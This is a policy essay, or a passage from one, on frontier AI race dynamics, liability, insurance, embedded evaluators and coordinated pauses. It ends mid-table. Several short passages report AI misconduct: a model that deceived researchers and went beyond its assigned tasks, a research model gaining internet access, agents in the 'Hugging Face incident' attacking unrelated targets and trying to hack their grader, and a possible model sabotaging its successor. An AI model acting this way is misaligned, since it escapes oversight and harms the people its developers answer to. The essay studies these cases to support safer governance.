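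Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60%. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one, and players who were behind also tended to take more risks. These patterns come from exploratory analyses done after the original hypotheses failed, so they need replication, and a company's board may be more calculating than a volunteer. Still, the experiment suggests that being certain that rivals are complying may do more to keep a developer careful than facing ever larger penalties.

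### Where enforcement could fail

Violations may be much harder to recognise in reality than in the game, where inspectors know carelessness when they find it. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they posed little risk. But the tests did not show that the risk was high, and longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. If a developer with full access to its own model cannot tell whether it has crossed a risk threshold, an outside inspector will struggle too.

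A regulator could instead require precautions that are easy to check, such as secure storage of weights or records of every large training run. Developers would probably comply, though they might then neglect whatever the regulator could not measure. The regulator could also make developers prove that their models are safe, so that uncertainty counts against release. That would block more dangerous models, but also more harmless ones.

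Developers could also meet a safety standard and then race harder in other ways. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists. Each company uses half its computing power to make models more capable and 5% for safety. The period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes the 75% from a published scenario and does not present it as an estimate.

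In Gan's model, a law requiring each company to use 25% of its computing power for safety would lower the chance of catastrophe to 53.6%. The chance would fall further if companies didn't also raise the share they use for capabilities from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. If a common rule limited capability research as well, the chance would be about 4%. The White House Accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does nothing to slow the race.

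Few governments would accept the restrictions needed to reach that 4%. Even with the original safety spending, the rule that is best for the companies jointly cuts capability research to less than a tenth of a percent of computing power and lengthens the period to 69 months. If the delay were capped at a year, the best common rule would leave a 47% chance of catastrophe. The exact numbers depend on invented inputs, but the conclusion that a standard should cover pace as well as precautions seems sound. Amodei's proposed waiting period between models would be a rule of this kind.

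Regulators may also be too weak to carry out their threats. A government may hesitate to close a company that its army and much of its economy rely on, and the company will know this. If officials carried out only half of the revocations they threatened, inspectors in the two-developer game would have to catch about 47% of violations instead of 24%.

The rules also have to cover everyone in the race. If they bind only one of the two developers, that developer becomes careful and its chance of winning drops from 50% to 20%, but the chance of disaster falls only from 20% to 16.4%. Regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom inside a state, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that this is much harder beyond its borders.

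### Can companies race to the top?

Amodei has long argued that competition can raise safety standards. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company can show that responsible practices are possible and then use the markets for talent and customers to push other companies into adopting them. Competitors can also copy the safety techniques the company publishes. The term does not refer to building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

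There is some evidence that competition can also improve safety. Within months of Anthropic publishing its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. Anthropic says the principles behind these policies later helped to shape the laws in California, New York and the European Union. Hadshar and Davidson add in a Forethought note that rivals have a reason to scrutinise one another's systems, and that companies will build safer products to the extent that customers want them and can tell which products are safer.

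That last condition is hard to meet. Customers notice when a coding assistant deletes their files, but they cannot easily tell whether a company might lose control of an unreleased model. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would also fall on other people, so even well-informed customers might pay too little to prevent one.

Amodei concedes that a company does more to improve others' practices when it is in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the improvement does not justify the acceleration. Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate". The Race to the Top is a weak reason to be first, since Amodei accepts that a company can also set an example from second place.

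### What developers did in 2026

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its original policy to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

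The company's explanation resembled the logic of the two-developer game. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

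Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risks. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will match them, waiting if necessary. But it doesn't promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival, where the danger is greatest. A promise to be careful when others are careful is also hard to keep, because in the game a developer that cheats a careful rival scores 64 instead of 49.

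The prospect of careless rivals was enough to weaken Anthropic's commitment, even though the company wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers thought the company had broken its word, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything.

The company may have been too pessimistic about acting alone. In Gan's model, if one of the three companies almost stops capability research, the other two slow down somewhat and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is only about 27% of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also includes commitment devices among the measures that can improve outcomes. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to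 favor speed over safety*, a company in that paper's model that convincingly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too. However, it is hard for a company to make a commitment convincing when it can rewrite that commitment itself.

OpenAI's decision later in the year to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, which no law required, fits the simple race model less well. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Press accounts said the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks.

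The company also stopped some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks in August, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, August 2026). *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes how the company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

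Caution does not always hurt a company as much as the two-developer game suggests. A model that deceives its users is a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to withhold its model, and it had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before. Waiting can even be profitable. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. But the pauses lasted days or weeks, and OpenAI alone decided when to end them, so they are weak evidence of whether it would accept a six-month delay while a rival pulled ahead.

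On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026). The organisers cited the promise Anthropic had dropped in February, and the signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

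On 30 November Anthropic announced the training delay and the pause in general releases. Eadicicco (2026) writes in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that both were meant to let safety measures keep up with development. The company had listed its shares eleven days earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (2026). Public criticism may have contributed to the decision, though Anthropic had been discussing a slower pace since September.

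In a little over nine months, the same company loosened its commitments and then tightened them again, both times by its own choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found only limited evidence on whether voluntary measures work in the long run. Events during the rest of the year give little reason to rely on such measures, though they show that competition does not always erode safety commitments.

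### Do rules slow careful firms and help reckless ones?

In the two-developer game, an enforced standard raises the payoff of a careful developer with a careless rival from 19.6 to 49. Even two careless developers would gain, each going from 40 to 49. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this is one reason companies call for regulation of their own industry. Some opponents of regulation argue that conscientious companies will obey new rules while reckless ones ignore them and take the lead, which is true of rules that are enforced unevenly.

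The more common version of the objection is that American rules would give China the lead. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that this objection rests on three false assumptions.

- Leads last. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safety for speed gets only a brief advantage in return.
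- Rules slow innovation. Abiri argues that clear rules can speed companies up by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards pushed carmakers towards electric vehicles.
- A lead gained by deregulation makes a country safer. Abiri answers that it spreads dangerous capabilities to adversaries and encourages everyone to deploy systems they cannot control.

The point about short leads is persuasive. If rivals catch up within months, being first is worth less, so a smaller penalty should be enough to keep developers careful. An essay in Lawfare argues that racing ahead often helps competitors, because they can copy, distil or reverse-engineer what the leader has built. But a brief lead could still be decisive if AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly.

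The evidence on innovation is less convincing. Much of the research Abiri draws on concerns environmental regulation, and a carmaker required to fit cleaner engines can still design new cars. A limit on how fast developers may train new models would slow them by design, so its supporters have to argue that the benefits justify the delay.

### Would teams inside a single project race too?

Merging the developers would remove the commercial reward for winning, but Hadshar and Davidson expect that teams inside a single project could still race each other to some extent. Two teams might compete for computing power, promotion or credit for training the system the project adopts. Each would have a reason to report good safety results early and delay tests that might reveal problems.

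This internal race would probably be milder. A losing team keeps its salaries and its access to the winner's work, so it has less to fear from coming second. The project's director can also set one safety standard for every team, read all their results, and give a careless team's work to its rival without going to court. In the race model's terms, a merger lowers enmity as well as the number of teams.

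The director would still have to find out which team had cut corners, and would have to rely on the same ambiguous tests as a regulator. The director might also be the one rushing the teams. If the government had promised to reach AGI before China, all the project's teams would face the same deadline.

Governments could also support a developer that puts safety before speed, without giving it a monopoly. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that such a developer could make private competitors more cautious too. This approach would work alongside binding standards and give the regulator another organisation ready to take over when a careless developer lost its licence.

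## Can liability and insurance make developers careful enough?

The law caps fines for breaching a safety standard, but damages in a lawsuit grow with the harm. Liability can therefore make developers careful about accidents they could afford to pay for, but it gives them much less reason to guard against a catastrophe that would cost more than the developer is worth. The proposals for strengthening that incentive depend on either smaller accidents happening first or someone estimating the risk beforehand.

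Most of the danger from an AI model falls on people outside the company developing it, but the threat of having to pay damages gives the developer a reason to consider that danger before release. Suppose a developer thinks its new model has a 5% chance of causing $2 billion of damage, and expects a court to make it pay in full (these numbers are invented). Releasing the model has an expected cost of $100 million, so the developer should be willing to spend up to that much to remove the risk. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil calls this incentive the key advantage of liability.

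### Does the victim have to prove fault?

Under negligence, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that reasonable care would have prevented the injury. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

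Negligence is a weak test for AI because courts apply it narrowly. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. A court would probably treat an AI developer the same way, asking whether the company ran the standard safety tests but not whether it should have released a model that nobody fully understood. A developer that followed normal industry practice would probably win, even if its engineers knew the practice was inadequate. The rule also gives companies little reason to invent better precautions.

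Victims would also have trouble getting evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has published a model bill that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few laboratories have the facts about an AI model's design and training.

It is unclear whether courts would extend strict liability to AI without a new law, because they generally reserve it for uncommon activities. Shavell (2024) criticises this restriction in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* because it exempts common activities, such as construction and the transmission of natural gas, however dangerous they are. Very few companies train frontier models but many people use them, so a court could classify the activity as common or uncommon.

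Supporters of strict liability tend to overlook that it can make customers pay for insurance twice. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* points out that many injured people already have health insurance. If companies must insure the same injuries, they pass the cost on through higher prices, and the gain in safety may not be worth it. This objection is serious for everyday injuries but matters less for catastrophes, which existing policies mostly don't cover.

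### When the harm is bigger than the company

Whichever rule applies, a court cannot collect more than the defendant owns. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay for the harm it might cause. If a firm worth $1 trillion has a new model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $100 billion. Society would benefit if the firm spent $20 billion on a precaution that removed the risk. But the firm can lose at most $1 trillion, so it expects to pay only $10 billion in damages and would refuse to take the precaution.

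In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making the firm pay before a catastrophe happens, when a smaller accident reveals the same danger. The firm would compensate the victims and also owe punitive damages for the catastrophe it had risked.

Weil illustrates this with an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking part. The drug harms 100 of them, causing $100,000 in damages to each. A court also finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. It divides that $2 billion among the victims, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

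The same approach would work on the trillion-dollar firm. Suppose its model also has a 10% chance of causing a warning case that does $1 billion of harm, and that the precaution would prevent this too. If a court set punitive damages at the $100 billion expected loss, the firm's costs without the precaution would be as follows.

| What might happen | Chance | What the firm would pay | Expected cost |
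|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 1% | $1 trillion, all it owns | $10 billion |
| Warning case, compensation | 10% | $1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Warning case, punitive damages | 10% | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| Total | | | $20.1 billion |

The firm now buys the precaution, but only by a narrow margin. If the precaution cost $30 billion, the firm would refuse it, although society would gain more than three times that amount. The warning case has only a one-in-ten chance of happening, so the court would have to award about $900 billion to make the firm face the whole expected loss.

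A firm worth $1 trillion could pay that much in damages, but not much more. Weil's rule of thumb is that if there are 1,000 warning cases for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the maximum insurable loss. The firm expects ten warning cases per catastrophe and can pay $1 trillion, so the limit is around $10 trillion. If warning cases were as rare as catastrophes, taking everything the firm owned would raise its expected cost only to $20 billion, the same as the cost of the precaution.

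### Where lawsuits fail

A developer could also get rid of the warning cases and leave the danger in place. For example, it might train a model out of small, visible deceptions without changing whatever would lead the model to exploit a much bigger opportunity. Weil accepts this problem in the discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and proposes basing punitive damages on how much the precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the large one.

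That is a lot to ask of a jury, which would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened. Weil replies that regulators must make similar estimates, and do so before any failure has provided evidence. But a regulator can order a company to secure its model weights without calculating the risk as precisely as a court must to award $100 billion in damages.

Current American law would rarely allow such awards. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to let them greatly exceed compensation, whereas in the clinical trial they are 200 times as large. Legislators would probably have to change the rules early, because courts cannot announce a policy before a case reaches them. If AI improves very quickly, the first cases may end too late to influence developers.

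Nobody could sue after human extinction, and after smaller disasters victims may be unable to show who caused the harm, especially if the model's weights were open. If terrorists built a biological weapon with a modified open model, the original developer might be liable, though it could blame whoever had modified the model. But if the release helped rival companies catch up, and the leading developer responded by rushing out a model that caused harm, Weil thinks no court could plausibly hold the open model's developer responsible. A foreign developer with no assets in the victims' country could also ignore a judgment against it.

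*Litigating Catastrophe* is more pessimistic. It argues that litigation can make catastrophic risk worse under the wrong conditions, and that the law should sometimes remove liabilities.

### Making developers buy insurance

Compulsory insurance would stop small companies from risking harm they could never pay for. For example, a hypothetical startup worth $1 billion might have a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of harm. Without insurance, it can lose at most its $1 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million. If it had to insure the full $20 billion, the premium would be at least $200 million, and the insurer could charge less for safer practices.

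An insurer also makes its own estimate of the risks. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, expects the most successful developers to be those that most underestimate the risks, a form of the winner's curse. Because the insurer bases the premium on its own estimate, even an optimistic developer has to pay now for a distant risk.

Several recent bills would use private auditors instead of insurers. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that auditors whom developers choose and pay have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Insurers, by contrast, lose their own money when they misjudge a risk. They would also reassess a developer before it starts a new frontier training run or releases open weights.

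Compulsory insurance works only for losses that insurers can cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) puts the commercial limit at about $20 billion for one company, which is 2% of the harm in the trillion-dollar example. Google and Microsoft could pay $20 billion themselves, so compulsory insurance would mainly change the incentives of smaller developers. Above the limit, the insurer couldn't pay the full damages either, and Weil concedes that its premium would be a poor guide to the most extreme risks.

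Insurers seem reluctant to provide even this much cover. The think tank CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes them pulling back from AI. Reti and Weil (2026) suggest catastrophe bonds in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*. Investors in these bonds earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Reti and Weil estimate that five developers each paying $10 million a year would support only $350 million to $500 million of initial cover.

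Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, therefore favours a narrow mandate. A single specialist insurer, preferably owned by the developers, would cover only catastrophic risks. Competing insurers might underprice the risk to win customers, and each would hesitate to fund safety research that helped the others.

### The nuclear precedent

The American nuclear industry has worked this way since Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of coverage. Each nuclear site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor.

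The two layers provide up to $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a surcharge. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to pay the remaining victims. In return, owners waive most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

No American accident has exhausted the first layer of insurance. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The American cap for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the cost of its worst possible accidents.

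Trout would copy much of this for AI, including the cap, but would set the cap well above what developers could pay on their own. Trout doubts that raising it much above $200 billion would make developers any more careful. Weil rejected the nuclear model in 2024, arguing that engineers know how to make reactors safe but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. Given that uncertainty, Weil wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. Defining a covered accident would also be harder for AI, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident".

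By 2026, Weil had nonetheless borrowed the shared second layer as one way to cover larger harms. Suppose five firms worth $1 trillion each had to share the cost of any catastrophe. The firm with the risky model would still expect to lose $10 billion, but so would each of its four rivals. Together the rivals would expect to lose $40 billion, so they would gain by forcing the firm to take the $20 billion precaution, or even by paying for it. In the nuclear industry, utilities set up a body to inspect one another. When one company ignored warnings, the body took them to the company's board and the regulator, and the chief executive lost his job.

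Even five such firms could pay only half of a $10 trillion loss. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, about a thousand times the Price-Anderson pool. For losses on that scale, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government act as the insurer of last resort, charge developers fees, and use the money to help fund safety research. The fees would work like a tax on risk, so officials would again have to estimate the risk.

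### Lawsuits and bills in 2025 and 2026

Most of the early lawsuits concern harm to individual users. In November 2025, seven families sued frontier developers, alleging that the companies' chatbots had caused psychosis and encouraged suicide. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it had made unfounded claims about the safety of its products, particularly for children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Private plaintiffs filed five more complaints that week.

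The states also warn of "rogue" agents and cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face incident. Iowa added a separate count over how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. This is the closest any of these suits comes to Weil's warning cases, since Weil traces the Hugging Face breach to weakened safeguards and failed containment, which would also be involved in the most serious scenarios.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people bring federal product-liability claims against AI developers and deployers (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 7 October 2026). The Senate's draft duty of care might also support lawsuits.

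According to BillTrack50, a Rhode Island bill would presume that an AI system had the state of mind a human would have had in similar circumstances. It would excuse the developer if the system met the standard of care expected of a human doing the same job. The court would judge the system's conduct, which victims can see, instead of the developer's. In March 2026, a committee recommended holding the bill for further study.

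Some legislators want to give developers more protection from lawsuits. California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have shielded developers that met a private organisation's standards. Connecticut enacted a milder pilot scheme, in which certification helps a company in court but does not fully protect it.

### Instead of regulation, or as well?

Weil wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI policy, with regulation filling the gaps, because regulators understand frontier models less well than developers do and are better at enforcing known precautions than at getting companies to discover new ones. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, the lawyers and researchers Weil was answering, would instead use liability to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Frazier thinks even that is premature, arguing that norms for AI are too new for courts to apply. Weil (2025) responds to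 this argument in *The Case for AI Liability*.

In a 2024 letter about a California bill, Anthropic preferred holding companies liable for actual catastrophes to enforcing rules before any harm. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now calls for regulation "in addition to" existing liability, "not either alone". In the same passage, which Mowshowitz quotes and endorses, Amodei says that obeying safety laws should not protect a company from lawsuits. But he would keep liability based on fault, which would leave the problems of proof that strict liability is meant to solve.

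The case for using both liability and regulation is stronger. Liability covers dangers that regulators failed to foresee, provided someone survives to sue and the defendant can pay. Regulation has to deal with the rest, including the extreme risks that lead people to consider a single AI project.

### Which of the four problems does liability reach?

Liability helps most with the race to the bottom. In the two-developer game, damages above about 213, a little over twice the value of winning, would keep both developers careful even without inspectors. But a developer worth less than the damages could not pay them in full, and would still be tempted to race.

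Liability can also reduce the risk that any one model is misaligned, but it doesn't limit how many models developers build. Ordinary liability does little to stop a single developer from releasing a dangerous model, because a developer that sincerely thinks its model is safe doesn't expect to be sued. Compulsory insurance is better because the developer would have to convince an insurer with money at stake before releasing the model.

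A single government-run project would largely escape this pressure. Sovereign immunity generally protects governments from lawsuits, and Weil notes that officials respond more to political incentives than to financial ones. A state AI project might copy the Department of Energy's arrangement with the private contractors that run its nuclear sites. The federal government ultimately pays for accidents there, but it can fine contractors for safety violations, and their employees can face criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the rules.

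Liability helps least with coordination failure. A developer may know that its rivals face the same damages but not whether they have slowed down. Pooled liability would give it a reason to find out, but no right to inspect their laboratories. Fear of lawsuits could also make companies more secretive, because a warning to another company might later be used as evidence against the sender.

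## Can rival developers share safety information and slow down together?

Rival developers can share safety information, and the biggest ones already do in small ways. Slowing down together is harder, because a developer will hold back only if it is confident the others will too. Outside evaluators could provide much of that confidence. But an agreement among companies to delay their products may be illegal in the United States, so a joint slowdown probably needs a government to order or at least approve it.

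### Why a slowdown that everyone wants can fail

Suppose two developers both prefer a joint slowdown to any other outcome. The table uses invented numbers to show how much each outcome is worth to one developer, and the other faces the same choice.

| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The developer slows down | 60 | 10 |
| The developer races | 50 | 40 |

The developer does best by matching its rival, slowing down if the rival slows down and racing if the rival races. Game theorists call this an assurance game. In the earlier two-developer race, by contrast, cutting corners was the better choice whatever the rival did.

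Suppose two developers each get 60 if both slow down and 40 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 10 and its rival gets 50. A developer that thinks its rival will slow down with probability p then expects 60p + 10(1 − p) from slowing down and 50p + 40(1 − p) from racing, so slowing down is better only if p is above 75%. If each thinks the other is 70% likely to slow down, both will race and get 40, even though both would prefer 60 and neither would gain by racing if the other slowed down.

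A joint slowdown is harder to sustain with more developers. Suppose there are five, and the slowdown fails if any one of them races. Even if each of a developer's four rivals has an independent 90% chance of slowing down, the chance that all four do is only about 66%, so the developer races.

Early warning can change the result, because a developer that quickly found out a rival was cheating could speed up again before it fell far behind. If being cheated then left it with 30 instead of 10, slowing down would be better whenever p is above 50%. The same five developers, with the same 66% chance, would all slow down, even though none of them had become more trustworthy or paid a fine.

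In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue that developers are more likely to cooperate when, among other conditions, they have high trust in each other and low exposure, which means that a developer loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.

It is unclear whether this game describes real developers. If a company would secretly prefer to race while its rivals slowed down (a payoff of more than 60 in the table, instead of 50), then reassurance about its rivals won't be enough to make it slow down, and penalties will be needed too. Companies that say they want to slow down may not know whether they have this preference until they have a chance to cheat.

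### Sharing incidents and test results

Incident reports are probably the easiest safety information to share. In the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. A company can only do that if it learns what went wrong. California and the European Union require incident reports, but these go to officials, not to other developers.

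Aviation had the same gap in sharing safety information until the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning to TWA's pilots.

The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which removes the names and issues alerts about hazards. NASA runs the system because pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could suspend their licences. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it to NASA within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

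People have filed more than two million reports, but it is hard to say how many crashes they prevented. The evidence is better for the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a later joint effort by airlines, manufacturers and the government that studies accidents and incidents and agrees on remedies. The FAA credits the team's work, along with new aircraft and regulations, with cutting the risk of death in American commercial aviation by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Nobody can say how much of that reduction came from sharing information.

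A safety reporting system for AI companies would need to separate the people who collect reports from the people who punish. Otherwise companies would keep quiet about near misses. The protection from punishment should not cover serious incidents, which a regulator has to know about to act.

Developers can also test one another's models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) thinks joint testing helps find individual companies' blind spots, but points out that this exercise covered only models already on the market. By that stage, the public has already been exposed to any danger a test reveals.

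The main permanent channel for sharing safety information is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It funds independent safety research and in March 2025 announced a voluntary information-sharing agreement among its members. Felstead found very few public details about how the agreement works, so outsiders cannot tell whether members share information that embarrasses them. Elon Musk's AI company was not a member, and a slowdown can fail if even one developer stays out.

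### When should everyone stop?

A joint slowdown also needs a trigger, so that developers do not have to negotiate in the middle of an emergency. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), which Felstead analyses, Alaga and Schuett propose the following sequence:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, and publishes no related research.
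3. The other developers hear about the failure and pause their work on similar models too.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The third step distinguishes this from ordinary caution, because it keeps the developer whose model failed from falling behind. But it also means that a developer can lose months because of another developer's model. A struggling company might even welcome a failed test that stopped everyone, so the evaluators would have to be independent of all the developers.

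A promise to stop competing is no use if the conditions that trigger it are vague. OpenAI's charter has long promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The typical condition is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead notes that the charter does not define a safety-conscious project or specify when one is close, so the lack of a clear standard is a bigger problem than the risk that OpenAI might change its terms.

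Even well-informed people can disagree about whether a company has crossed a safety threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with access to a private version and much other internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a threshold binds several companies, someone therefore needs the authority to decide that one of them has reached it, and that probably should not be the company itself.

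### Who could confirm that rivals comply?

Embedded evaluators could check whether a developer was keeping its promises without revealing its secrets to competitors. An evaluator who worked inside every frontier company could tell each one only whether the others had complied.

Evaluators who only see finished models cannot check whether a developer has kept a promise to slow down. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also sabotage its successor while only staff were using it. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument is a good one, since a promise to slow down is about training, which outsiders cannot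 see in a finished product.

Anthropic was the first to try this. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR received employee-like access in October, and the company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the METR team had six people. Six people may be enough to investigate particular questions, but they would struggle to watch everything at a company of Anthropic's size.

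Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Rivals may reasonably wonder how tough an evaluator will be on a business partner. Weil raised the same objection to auditors whom developers choose and pay.

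American nuclear utilities inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, visit each plant roughly every two years and grade it. INPO does not publish the grades, but executives across the industry learn how their plants compare, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

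Safety improved a great deal afterwards. Emergency shutdowns fell from around seven per reactor per year in 1980 to about one or fewer by the late 1990s. The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), gives INPO much of the credit. The title refers to the executives' belief that an accident at any one plant could ruin them all. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after 1979, and its power to close a plant made INPO's criticism harder to ignore. Peer inspection can also miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, which INPO and the commission had both missed.

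Utilities also had less to lose from helping one another, since most sold electricity in separate territories. AI developers compete for the same customers, and explaining what went wrong in a training run may help a rival succeed with its next one. So although INPO is a good model for inspection, it is a poor one for open sharing among members.

Some secrets should therefore go only to a state body. It could receive details of dangerous capabilities, training plans and security flaws, compare them across companies, and tell each developer only what it needed to know. But a database of every developer's secrets would be a valuable target for spies, and companies would have to trust officials not to favour one of them.

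### Is it legal to slow down together?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal in themselves, whatever the motive. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. An exchange of safety tests would normally fall under the rule of reason, but a promise not to train or release better models looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output.

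Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise a coordinated pause, and Felstead assesses the legal risk of each.

| Type of pause | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
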